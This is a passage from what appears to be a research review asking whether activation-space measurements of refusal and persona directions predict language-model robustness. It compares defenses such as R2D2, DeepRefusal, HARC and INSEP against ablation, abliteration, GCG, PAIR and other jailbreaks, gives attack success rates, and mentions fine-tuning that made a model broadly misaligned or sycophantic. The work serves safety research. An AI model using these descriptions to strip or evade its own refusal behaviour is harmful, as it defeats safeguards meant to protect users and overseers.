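Later training may have changed how the rest of the model uses the direction. The fine-tuned version might also refuse through another mechanism that the later versions rely on less. Either would change the ablation effect without necessarily changing the activations in which Labunets measured stable rank. As Labunets notes, stable rank measures how concentrated the activations are, not how much a direction influences behavior. The stages also differed in their data, training methods and number of updates,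 so the comparison cannot show which change made refusal easier to ablate.

The laboratory could face the same difficulty. Even if its two copies had the same stable rank, ablation might remove far more of the behavior from one than from the other.

### Ablation and attack prompts

Ablation removes a direction from a model's activations outright, but a prompt can change the activations only in ways that some text produces. Resistance to ablation predicts resistance to prompts only if successful prompts work by suppressing the same direction.

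There is some evidence that jailbreak prompts suppress the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found an apparently meaningless string that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests. With the string added, the model's activations on those requests aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as they did on harmless requests. Random strings of the same length left the alignment high, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. The successful string also shifted the attention of the attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction from the harmful instruction to the string itself. This test covered only one string on one model, but Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak prompt all weakened alignment with the refusal direction, by up to 83 percent.

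Weaker alignment under an attack does not prove that the attack works by weakening alignment, since a jailbreak might disrupt some earlier step and so reduce both alignment and refusal. Coalson and Hong also averaged alignment over layers, which could hide the middle-layer activity that Yin, Han and Li found during successful jailbreaks. A more direct test would be to restore the component while the jailbreak prompt is present and check whether refusal returns.

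Arditi and colleagues also measured ablation and prompt attacks on the same six models. They used 159 harmful requests and counted how often each attack produced a harmful answer. GCG automatically searches for a string to add to each request, and PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. They ran all the prompt attacks with each model's default system prompt, and tested ablation both with and without it. All figures are percentages.

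| Model | Ablation, with system prompt | Ablation, without it | GCG | PAIR | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6 | 79.9 | 34.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9 | 61.0 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4 | 62.9 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.5 | 58.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3 | 74.8 | 83.5 | 51.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0 | 79.2 | not tested | 54.5 | 42.2 |

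With the system prompt, ablation separates the two families, since every Qwen model was easier to break than every Llama model by any of these methods. Within Llama 2, ablation does not rank the models by their vulnerability to the other attacks. The 70-billion-parameter model was the most resistant to ablation, with a success rate of 4.4 percent, but the most vulnerable to GCG, which succeeded 36.0 percent of the time. PAIR succeeded equally often on the 7-billion and 70-billion models, although ablation worked about five times as often on the smaller one.

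Without the system prompt, ablation succeeded on 61 to 80 percent of requests in all six models, and the gap between the families mostly disappeared. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, which might support refusal without relying on the ablated direction. But Arditi and colleagues found that the prompt's content did not fully explain the difference between the families. Whatever kept Llama 2 70B refusing after ablation did not stop GCG from succeeding on more than a third of the requests.

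Ablation and prompt attacks agreed more closely when researchers compared two settings within the same model. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal in ordinary conversation with refusal when the model would act through a software tool. The experiment removed the direction in increasing amounts and recorded the amount at which refusal failed on each prompt. In every model where refusal failed in both settings, it failed with less of the direction removed for tool use than for conversation. Refusal was also weaker for tool use under GCG.

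The two settings shared the same weights, prompts and ablated direction, so differences in pretraining or in the quality of the vector could not have produced the gap. The graded doses were also more informative than full removal, which might have ended refusal in both settings and hidden the difference. The laboratory could use the same design to find where one copy's intent-following is weakest, for example by comparing plain questions with questions in an unusual dialect. Comparing its two copies would be harder, because each copy would need a different direction and different prompts.

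## Training that changes the direction, and whether robustness follows

Most of the evidence so far compares finished models, which may differ in size, pretraining data and many other ways besides the geometry of refusal. A fine-tuning experiment removes many of these differences. The researcher starts from one model, saves checkpoints during training, and measures the direction and the attack success rate at each. If a measurement of the direction predicts robustness, it should change along with the attack success rate.

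A measurement and robustness can rise together simply because both increase with training. Researchers can check for this by training a second copy in a different way for the same number of steps. If the measurement tracks robustness in only one of the runs, it is probably not what makes the model robust. A better test is to train the model twice, once with a term in the objective that changes the direction's geometry and once without it. If the model trained without the term is less robust, the term made the difference, although it may have done so by changing something other than the measured quantity.

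### Two ways of fine-tuning Mistral 7B

*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two fine-tuning runs of the same Mistral 7B base model. One used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on chat conversations. The other used R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), a form of adversarial training that keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each step, the automatic search method GCG improves eight of these prompts against the current model. Training then makes the harmful answers less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while the model keeps learning from ordinary conversations. Both runs lasted 500 steps and used the same learning rate and random seed.

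The team took measurements at steps 50, 100, 250 and 500, and at an earlier reference checkpoint, the first at which the model refused consistently (step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for the ordinary run). They measured robustness by replaying one fixed set of GCG attacks at every checkpoint. They also generated new attacks at three R2D2 checkpoints. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Three annotators rated answers to 60 harmless requests without knowing which checkpoint had produced each one. All figures in the table are percentages, and a dash means the team reported no result.

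| | Reference | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 250 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2: replayed attacks that succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 25.0 |
| R2D2: new GCG attacks that succeed | – | 0 | – | 41.5 | 61.3 |
| R2D2: safe prompts refused | 100 | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 22.8 |
| R2D2: fully helpful answers | 0 | 0 | – | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| Ordinary: replayed attacks that succeed | 64.0 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 58.8 | 57.8 |
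| Ordinary: safe prompts refused | 28.4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Ordinary: fully helpful answers | 5.0 | 23.3 | – | 28.3 | 21.7 |

### Robustness from refusing everything

At step 50, R2D2 had an attack success rate of zero, but it also refused every safe prompt and gave no useful answer to any of the 60 harmless requests. Any model that always refuses would also score zero, whatever its activations look like, so the early R2D2 checkpoints are not evidence that a particular geometry makes a model robust.

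Partial over-refusal distorts comparisons in the same way. Suppose attacks succeed on 40 percent of attempts, and a developer changes the model to refuse a random half of all requests. Attack success falls to 20 percent, though the model is no better at recognizing harm or resisting attacks. A measurement that tracked the general tendency to refuse would then appear to predict robustness.

The two runs are easier to compare by step 500, when R2D2 gave fully helpful answers to 15 of the 60 requests and the ordinary model to 13. R2D2 still refused more of the safe prompts, by 15 percentage points, but this difference seems too small to explain why replayed attacks succeeded 25.0 percent of the time on R2D2 and 57.8 percent on the ordinary model.

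New attacks make R2D2's advantage doubtful. At step 500, newly generated GCG attacks succeeded against R2D2 61.3 percent of the time, and an attack that evolves readable jailbreak prompts succeeded 27.0 percent. Lan and colleagues generated new attacks only against R2D2, so their study does not show which model is more robust to an adaptive attacker. The ordinary model might do even worse against attacks made for it.

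### Drift, rank and layer

Three geometric quantities might have predicted these results: how far the refusal directions turned during training, how many directions they occupied, and which layer held the most useful one. To measure the first, drift, the team computed the difference in means at every candidate layer and at five template tokens for each checkpoint. They stacked these differences as the rows of a matrix and found the three directions that account for most of their combined squared length. They then compared the subspace these directions span with the one from the reference checkpoint. The largest angle between the two subspaces is 0 degrees if they coincide and can reach 90 degrees.

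At step 500, this angle was 53.3 degrees in the ordinary run and 42.6 degrees in the R2D2 run. The model from the ordinary run had drifted further but was less robust to the replayed attacks, so a large rotation does not imply strong refusal. Drift accompanied a loss of robustness only in the R2D2 run, where attack success rose from 0 percent at the reference checkpoint to 25.0 percent at step 500. In the ordinary run, it fell slightly over the same period, from 64.0 to 57.8 percent.

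To see whether refusal had spread over more directions, the team used effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the matrix's squared length that lies along direction i. If one direction has 95 percent and another has 5 percent, the effective rank is 1.22. The effective rank stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, so R2D2 was robust at the early checkpoints without the matrix visibly spreading over more directions.

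This is compatible with Labunets's finding that refusal is harder to ablate when stable rank is higher, because the two matrices differ. Each row of Labunets's matrix is an individual request, while each row of Lan's is an average at a particular layer and token position. Refusals of different requests could therefore become more varied without changing Lan's stable rank. The low rank also makes the drift figures harder to interpret. At least 95 percent of the squared length lay along a single direction, so the largest angle may mostly reflect changes in the subspace's two minor directions.

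For the third quantity, Lan and colleagues looked for the best direction at each checkpoint. They considered only directions whose removal barely changed the model's next-token predictions on safe prompts. Among these, they favored directions that, when added, made safe prompts look harmful in the activations and, when removed, made harmful prompts look safe. In the R2D2 run, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in layer 0 at steps 250 and 500. Late-layer directions could still separate harmful from safe prompts after the move, but removing them changed the model's predictions on safe prompts too much for them to qualify.

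In the R2D2 run, the best direction moved to an early layer as the model became less robust. In the ordinary run, it made the same move by step 50, but attack success fell from 64.0 to 50.5 percent over that period. The layer therefore does not predict robustness across the two runs either. The best direction's score did fall from 1.84 at step 100 to 1.13 at step 250 as R2D2 became easier to attack, but over-refusal also fell.

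The two runs' scores are not on a common scale because the team chose a separate set of candidate directions for each. The team also measured drift from a different reference checkpoint in each run. The study used one base model, one random seed and two training methods, which is enough to provide counterexamples to a simple rule but not to establish a new one.

### When removing a direction increases refusal

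Lan and colleagues found that removing the three main directions at layer 0 made R2D2 at step 500 comply less often, the opposite of what we would expect if those directions produced refusal. The success rate of replayed attacks fell from 25.0 percent to zero, refusal of safe prompts rose from 22.8 to 96.8 percent, and fully helpful answers fell from 25.0 to 3.3 percent. Removing only the best direction cut attack success to 0.3 percent and raised refusal of safe prompts only to 36.4 percent.

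One possible explanation is that the direction also encodes when a request is safe, since it is a difference between harmful and safe prompts and can carry information about either. R2D2 first learned to refuse everything and later learned to answer some requests. If those exceptions depend on the direction, removing it would return the model to refusing by default. The team did not test this. The effect was much weaker in the ordinary run, where removing three directions lowered attack success from 57.8 to 48.8 percent and barely changed over-refusal.

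Ablation can therefore increase or decrease the behavior, depending on what the model does when the information is missing. The laboratory in the opening example would need to test its intent-following copy after ablation on ordinary requests as well as on those designed to test the behavior.

Researchers would also need to read the model's answers, because low rates of refusal and attack success don't show that the answers are usable. At step 50, removing three directions reduced R2D2's refusal of safe prompts from 100 percent to zero while attack success stayed at zero, but all of its answers to the 60 harmless requests were empty or nonsensical.

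### Training while the direction is missing

R2D2 changes the geometry only as a side effect of training on attacks. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed it deliberately with DeepRefusal, a method that teaches a model to refuse while parts of its refusal direction are missing. During training, each activation h is replaced by

h − Q·M·(h · r̂)r̂

where Q is a random switch for the layer and M is a random switch for the token. Each switch is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Both must be 1 for the direction to disappear, so with p = 0.5 the training removes it from about a quarter of the activations. The team computed r̂ once, from the original model, and kept it fixed. They also trained the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.

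The team could vary p to change how often the direction was missing while keeping the rest of the training the same. The table gives the results on Llama 3 8B as percentages. In the second column, the attacker removes the refusal direction computed from the defended model itself. The code attack disguises a harmful request as a programming task.

| p | Direction removal succeeds | GCG succeeds | Code attack succeeds | Safe prompts refused |
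|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50 | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34 | 14.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22 | 0.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 49.5 |

This is good evidence that training without the direction can make a model more robust to prompts. The code attack was not part of the training, yet its success rate fell from 46.7 to 0.8 percent when p rose from 0 to 0.3. Over-refusal rose by only 3.5 percentage points, too little to account for the improvement. At higher values of p, some of the apparent robustness may come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

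The table also shows that resistance to ablation can be a poor guide to resistance to prompts. At p = 0.3, removing the direction still worked nearly as often as at p = 0, but the code attack almost never worked. Two other versions of the method gave a similar result. In the version that used a different direction for each layer, direction removal succeeded on 77.4 percent of requests and GCG on 68 percent. In the version that recomputed the direction during training, direction removal succeeded on 75.8 percent and GCG on 14 percent.

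The effect of the training also varied between base models. DeepRefusal reduced the code attack's success rate from 89.6 percent to zero on Gemma 7B, but only from 86.5 to 73.5 percent on Mistral 7B. After refusal training on the same data without the random removal, the attack succeeded on Mistral 77.5 percent of the time, or 92.5 percent when the training included the openings of harmful answers.

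On Llama 2 7B, the result depended on which direction the attacker removed. Removing the original model's direction no longer worked at all, but removing a direction recomputed from the defended model succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, compared with 90.4 percent before the defense. An attacker who had only the original direction would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness. Llama 3 8B with a different defense, Circuit Breakers, showed the opposite pattern: removing the defended model's own direction succeeded 1.2 percent of the time, and removing the original model's direction succeeded 48.0 percent of the time. As in the comparison by Abbas and colleagues, a fair test has to try both directions.

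The attack on DeepRefusal is partly adaptive because it recomputes the direction, and GCG also adapts its strings to a model. The code attack and the human-written jailbreaks used existing templates. Xie and colleagues measured over-refusal rates of 8.5 to 30.5 percent on 200 prompts across the four models at p = 0.5. But the training data contained 500 other prompts from the same two benchmarks, so over-refusal may be higher on unfamiliar safe prompts.

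### Different attacks disturb different directions

A defense may stop some attacks and not others partly because attacks change the activations in different ways. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two directions, one for recognizing harm and one for refusing, to study successful jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B. Persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character, left the harm direction active but suppressed the refusal direction. Attacks that rewrote the request in more innocent language did the reverse. Code attacks suppressed both, so the activations closely resembled those for a harmless request.

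The projection on the refusal direction would therefore detect some successful jailbreaks and miss others. The pattern was less clear on Qwen 2.5 7B, where the persona and rewriting attacks kept moderate to high projections on both directions, while code attacks again looked harmless.

The harm direction often became active again after the model had started to comply. Chua and colleagues computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the response and found that the harm direction was active in both models as they produced the content, most strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks.

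HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) tries to make the two directions active together. For each harmful training prompt, the method adds a penalty of

max(0, 0.5 − c₁) + max(0, 0.5 − c₂)

where c₁ is the cosine between the activation and the harm direction, and c₂ is the cosine with the refusal direction. If c₁ is 0.7 and c₂ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises c₂. The method applies the same penalty to the response tokens, and penalizes positive cosines on harmless prompts. Nothing in the formula makes refusal depend on recognizing harm. The two directions become linked only because training rewards the model for activating both on the same prompts.

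The team tested how much the penalty contributes by training other versions on the same data without it. The attack columns below give an automatic judge's harmfulness ratings for Llama 3.1 8B, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.290 does not mean that 29 percent of attacks succeeded. The last column gives the share of safe prompts the model refused.

| Training | Rewriting | Persuasion | Code | Safe prompts refused |
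|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.470 | 0.655 | 0.350 | 0.109 |
| Refusals only | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.455 | 0.239 |
| Refusals, keeping normal answers to harmless prompts | 0.180 | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.065 |
| The same, with coupling | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0.290 | 0.035 |

The last two rows differ only in the coupling. Adding it made all three attacks less harmful and lowered over-refusal, so the improvement did not come from refusing more prompts of every kind. Training on refusals alone did slightly better against rewriting attacks but refused more than twice as many safe prompts as the untrained model.

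The geometry also gave some indication of which attacks would remain dangerous. After training with HARC, activations for the rewriting attack moved close to those for plain harmful requests, while activations for the code attack stayed near those for harmless requests. Coupling also reduced the code attack least in relative terms. This is suggestive, but only these two attack types appear in both the projections and the robustness tests.

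Coupling at both the prompt and the response did not make either model more robust than coupling at the prompt only. Across the same three attacks on Llama, average harmfulness was 0.120 with coupling at the prompt only, 0.113 at the response only, and 0.120 at both. On Qwen, prompt-only coupling gave the lowest average harmfulness, 0.147, compared with 0.173 for both. Coupling at both positions mainly reduced over-refusal.

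HARC is one of the few methods here with results on much larger models. On Llama 3.1 70B, average harmfulness across four attacks fell from 0.618 to 0.064, and on Qwen 2.5 72B it fell from 0.523 to 0.148. Over-refusal rose on both models, and for Qwen it went from 2.7 to 14.8 percent on one of the two benchmarks.

Chua and colleagues took all their jailbreak prompts from existing collections and did not test an attacker who knew which directions HARC had coupled. In a fine-tuning attack on Llama 3.1 8B, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo HARC, whereas Circuit Breakers resisted up to about 400. The team suggests that HARC is easier to undo because it changes only a small part of the activation space.

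### Making the refusal direction uninformative

INSEP takes a different approach and tries to make the refusal direction useless to an attacker. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, designed it against abliteration, an attack that permanently removes the refusal direction from a model's weights. INSEP trains the model to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along this direction, by reducing

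(m₊ − m₋)² / (v₊ + v₋)

This quantity is half of d′². At each step, the method picks the prompts currently easiest to separate and recomputes the direction from them. Other terms in the objective preserve the model's refusals of harmful requests and its normal answers to harmless ones. The last term trains the model to refuse even when an attacker has already written the start of a compliant answer.

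On Llama 3.2 1B, d′ along the difference in means fell from 5.40 to about 0.08. A classifier that could use any linear direction still separated the two groups almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998. The team also removed the difference in means and scored the harm in the models' answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.540 and the INSEP model scored 0.032.

The INSEP model resisted an attack that broke the original model, even though it had almost no separation along the refusal direction, so robust refusal does not require a high d′. Lee's damaged models still had good separation after refusal had disappeared. These results show that separability and refusal can change independently.

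The direction that still separated the groups was no more useful to the attacker. Removing it from the INSEP model produced a harm score of 0.036. It also separated harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, which suggests it reflects the prompt's content more than the decision to refuse.

To test the separability term, Brugere and colleagues trained INSEP on Qwen 2.5 7B without it. Harm after removing the difference in means was 0.381, compared with 0.052 for the full method. Leaving out the term did not increase harm from a prewritten opening (0.010 without the term, 0.022 with it) or from an edit that removes the same direction and adds an offset (0.037 without, 0.053 with). Reducing separability protected the model against some weight edits but did not improve resistance to the prewritten opening, the only prompt-like attack in the evaluation.

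### A ranking that depends on the attack

Brugere and colleagues also compared seven defenses under five attacks on eight base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives average harm for the undefended models and for four of the defenses, including latent adversarial training, which was also in Abbas's comparison. Representation rerouting, the method behind Circuit Breakers, moves harmful activations away from where the original model had them. ART trains the model to keep refusing after an estimated direction is removed.

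| Defense | Remove difference in means | Remove it with an offset | Remove several local directions | Automated search over edits | Prewritten opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 | 0.036 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.436 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.506 | 0.003 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.281 | 0.286 | 0.242 | 0.571 | 0.161 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
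| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 | 0.339 |

Latent adversarial training was the weakest of the four defenses when the attacker only removed the difference in means, and it was barely better than no defense. It was the strongest when the attacker added an offset or wrote the opening of the answer. A measurement could therefore appear to predict robustness under one attack but not under another, even with the same models.

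A broken model can also get a good harm score. Llama 3.2 1B with latent adversarial training had an average harm score of 0.003 but refused 86 percent of safe prompts. The team checked for this by measuring over-refusal, coherence, whether answers addressed the question, and general knowledge. INSEP had the highest combined score on all eight base models when the team averaged harm over the attacks, and on seven when they used each defense's worst attack.

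Each attack adapted to the defense by estimating its directions from the defended model and choosing the layer where removing them worked best. A stronger version also searched over the last five token positions. On Llama 3.2 1B, this raised INSEP's worst-case harm to 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP to cover all five positions lowered that harm to 0.133. The team did not test an attacker who optimizes a new direction against the defended model, or one who searches for jailbreak prompts.

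After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, the INSEP model's harm score was 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. Every other defense also ended within 0.07 of the undefended model, although their scores under the worst weight edit had ranged from near zero to 0.701. Even a measurement that perfectly ranked these defenses by their resistance to weight edits would therefore be of almost no use in predicting how well they withstand fine-tuning.

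## Scores for whole models computed from activations

Some researchers compute a single score for a whole model from its activations, then compare the scores of many models with the results of behavioral tests. They report success, although a single score would seem a poor substitute for testing if the ranking of defenses depends on the attack. Their method is close to what the laboratory with two copies wants to do.

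A score computed from activations can rank models correctly by robustness for uninteresting reasons. Models from different developers differ in size and amount of safety training, and anything that increases with safety training will tend to correlate with robustness. The share of plain harmful requests that a model refuses might predict its robustness just as well, and measuring it doesn't require access to the activations.

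### N-GLARE

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *N-GLARE*, compute their score from four kinds of conversation:

- Benign: ordinary conversations.
- Jailbreak: recorded attacks that unfold over several turns.
- Plain query: the harmful request behind each attack, put to the model repeatedly without disguise.
- Ideal refusal: the user's side of the jailbreak, with a fixed refusal in place of the assistant's replies.

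At each turn, the team records the tested model's last-token activations just before it would reply, but does not have it write the reply. The team averages these activations within the lower, middle and upper layers, and each conversation becomes a path through activation space. Paths differ in length, so the team marks each point by the share of the path's total length covered so far, from 0 to 1.

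They then find the few directions along which the benign activations vary most. An activation's residual is the part of it that lies outside the span of these directions, and it points away from the benign region. The turning angle is the angle between the residual and the path's next step. If the benign region is the horizontal axis and the activation is at (2, 1), the residual is (0, 1). A step of (1, 1) is at 45 degrees to the residual and leads away from the benign region, while a step of (1, −1) is at 135 degrees and leads back.

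The team cuts the paths into slices and, in each slice, compares the angles from two kinds of conversation using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and largest if they do not overlap. Adding the divergences over all slices and averaging over the three groups of layers gives the separability of the two kinds, JSS. With J for jailbreak, B for benign, P for plain query and R for ideal refusal,

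score = ½ · JSS(J, B) / JSS(P, B) + ½ · min JSSₛ(J, R) / max JSSₛ(J, R)

where JSSₛ is the divergence in slice s. The first ratio is high if the model's activations respond to a disguised request almost as strongly as to an undisguised one. The second is high if the jailbreak path stays about equally distinct from the refusal path throughout, and low if the difference collapses at some point. If the first ratio is 1.2/2.0 and the second is 0.1/0.5, the score is 0.4.

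Lin and colleagues compared this score with each model's average safety under about 20 attack strategies, including GCG and PAIR, in more than 7,000 test cases. The abstract mentions more than 40 models, and the appendix lists 36, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The jailbreak conversations used to compute the score came from other datasets, so they probably did not include most of these attacks. Lin and colleagues describe the rankings of models by score and by average safety as strongly consistent, and as nearly identical within some subsets of models. They plot the agreement as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, but do not state its value.

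The numbers in the appendix are much less favorable. It lists both ratios and an overall safety score for 35 of the models. The two ratios, averaged as the formula requires, have a rank correlation of only about 0.12 with overall safety. Llama 3 8B Instruct has the lowest average, 0.16, but the third-highest overall safety. The plots compare models within families, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but a score that works only within families could not be used to rank models from different developers.

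The same table has a column headed "None", which presumably gives the results without any attack. If so, refusals without an attack predicted robustness better than the internal score did, since the column's rank correlation with overall safety is about 0.49. This interpretation is uncertain because Llama 2 7B Chat scores only 46.8 in that column, while Arditi and colleagues found that it refused nearly all plain harmful requests.

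The ranking also depends on the conversations used to compute it. When Lin's team replaced one set of jailbreak conversations with another, the old and new rankings of ten models had an average correlation of 0.715. Replacing the benign conversations gave an average correlation of 0.701.

N-GLARE may work better for following a single model through training. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one base model in two opposite directions, rewarding safe answers in some runs and harmful answers in others. Separability correlated with refusal in the same way in both, so the correlation can't come just from two quantities growing with the number of steps. In about three quarters of the runs that rewarded harmful answers, separability started to change several measurements earlier than the behavior did. When training rewarded safe answers, separability led the refusal rate in 64 to 74 percent of cases,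 depending on which conversations the team compared. It did not consistently lead the rate of unsafe answers; in one comparison, it led in 45 percent of cases and lagged in 48 percent. Separability could be useful as an early warning of a change in refusal during training, but the laboratory wants to know which of two finished copies will withstand attack.

Lin and colleagues estimate that computing their score takes under 1 percent of the tokens that red teaming (testing by simulated attack) takes. The method does save computation because the model writes nothing, but this figure exaggerates the saving because it counts each pass through a conversation as one token, however long the conversation is.

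### The Refusal Alignment Score

The Refusal Alignment Score, from *RAS* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), estimates only whether a modified version of an open-weight model still refuses as the original did. All versions of a model share one pretraining run, so the score avoids the problem that Chang and colleagues found with directions from separate runs.

The team takes the official chat model as a reference and computes its refusal direction at each layer from 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts. They then choose a range of layers by hand. For each version M, they average the cosines between its activations and the reference's direction over those layers. Half of this average, s(M), comes from the 11 harmful prompts and half from the same requests in a jailbreak framing, such as role play. The drop from the reference is

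d = s(reference) − s(M)

A few versions with known behavior set the scale. Let b be the median drop among those that comply with at least 80 percent of harmful requests. The score is

RAS = 100 / (1 + exp(5(γd/b − 0.75)))

where γ adjusts for model families in which a given drop goes with a larger or smaller rise in compliance. The reference itself has d = 0 and so always scores 97.7, even if it often complies with harmful requests.

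For Llama 3.1 8B, s(reference) is 0.238, b is 0.378 and γ is 0.971. A version with s = −0.103 has a drop of 0.341, which gives a RAS of about 35. The table applies the formula to the reference and to four of the seven versions used to set the scale. The last column is the percentage of harmful requests that each version did not comply with.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | s | RAS | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
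| Official chat model | 0.238 | 98 | 89 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.061 | 81 | 72 |
| Lexi Uncensored V2 | 0.004 | 68 | 6 |
| Uncensored | −0.103 | 35 | 37 |
| Abliterated | −0.168 | 19 | 7 |

The score roughly matches behavior for four of the five models. The exception is Lexi Uncensored, which complied with 94 percent of harmful requests but scored nearly as high as Nemotron Nano. Like the models from which Lee and colleagues removed refusal, it seems to have kept much of the original model's internal response to harmful prompts, even though it rarely refuses them.

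The main test used 18 other versions, six each of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 2.5 7B. RAS had a Pearson correlation of 0.934 and a rank correlation of 0.851 with the rate of non-compliance, and it ordered 83 percent of pairs correctly. Among the Gemma versions, the rank correlation was 0.771, with an interval from 0 to 1.

These correlations are high, but the test measured compliance with direct harmful requests, without any jailbreak. RAS therefore predicts how often a model refuses such requests. The comparison doesn't show whether a version with a higher score would withstand more attacks, even though half of the score comes from jailbreak prompts.

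The choice of versions also made the test easier. Eight of the 18 have names containing "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic", which mark models whose makers removed refusal on purpose. If all eight complied more than the other ten, a score that only separated the two groups, and ordered the models at random within each, would have an average rank correlation of 0.74 and order 76 percent of pairs correctly. Much of the reported accuracy could therefore come from detecting which models had lost their refusal. Abliteration removes a refusal direction, so almost by definition it would tend to lower alignment with that direction. One of the Qwen targets also has the same name as a version used to set the scale.

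Huang and colleagues show the relationship most clearly in a series of 12 edits to Llama, each of which removed a little more of the refusal directions from the weights. As s fell from 0.238 to −0.163, compliance rose from 11 to 90 percent. Here too, the edit changes almost the same thing the score measures. A stricter test would include models like those Brugere and colleagues trained with INSEP, which refuse harmful requests even though harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction. RAS might rate such models as unsafe.

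The time RAS saves depends on the model family. For a single Llama version, computing RAS took 545 seconds, including setup, and measuring compliance directly took 572. The gap was much wider for Qwen (339 seconds against 2,025) and Gemma (227 against 6,310). With five versions, RAS was 3.2 to 80.5 times faster. These times exclude choosing the layers and running the behavioral tests needed to set the scale. Those tests covered the reference and five to seven other versions in each family, so a laboratory comparing only two copies has little reason to use RAS instead of counting refusals.

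### Persona vectors

N-GLARE and RAS both concern refusal. The main evidence about other trained behaviors comes from persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The researcher instructs the model to show the trait in one set of responses and avoid it in another, then takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses this procedure for 53 traits, averaging activations over all the tokens of each response.

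Persona vectors can help explain how fine-tuning changes a model's character. Training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior far beyond that task. In one case, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it became misaligned in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors predict and control the personality shifts that such training produces.

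The vectors here predict how much more sycophantic or malicious a model's answers become after training, which is separate from how well the behavior resists pressure. Two models could move equally far along a sycophancy vector and flatter users equally often, yet one might stop as soon as a user asked for blunt criticism while the other continued. A correlation between the shift and a model's ordinary answers cannot be used to distinguish these two models.

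*Neural Transparency* (2025) compares projections of a model's activations onto persona vectors with the trait level, from 1 to 5, specified in the system prompt. The projections rose with the level, though only weakly for hallucination. They show that the model has registered the instruction, but they don't measure how long the model would keep following it.

A persona vector can also exist long before anyone trains the persona. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and finds that they still steer the finished chat model. The laboratory could therefore find a usable direction for intent-following that its own training did little to create. Lee and colleagues similarly found that base models already separate harmful and harmless prompts well.

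### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of whether a persona measurement predicts failure. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all larger than most of the models discussed so far. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and collected 1,200 responses per role. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it responds as its usual assistant, minus its average activation over the roles it fully played. A high projection onto this axis means the model is behaving like its usual assistant.

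To test whether leaving this persona makes harmful behavior more likely, the team ran two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 roles and answered one of ten harmless questions. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful questions. For each of the 2,750 combinations of role and harmless question, the team recorded a projection from the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second.

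Openings that moved the model further from the assistant end of the direction tended to lead to more harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The projection therefore accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variation in harmful answers between openings. Openings that left the model near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, but those that moved it far away had mixed effects. For example, playing an angel and playing a demon moved the model about equally far, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

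This is a prediction across prompts within one model, like the correlation Chang and colleagues found between projection and refusal. It is better than much of the other evidence in one respect, because Lu and colleagues measured the projection before the model saw the harmful question. But it shows only which conversations are likely to go wrong, and does not rank the three models. Each model also has its own axis, so the same projection value may not mean the same thing in all three.

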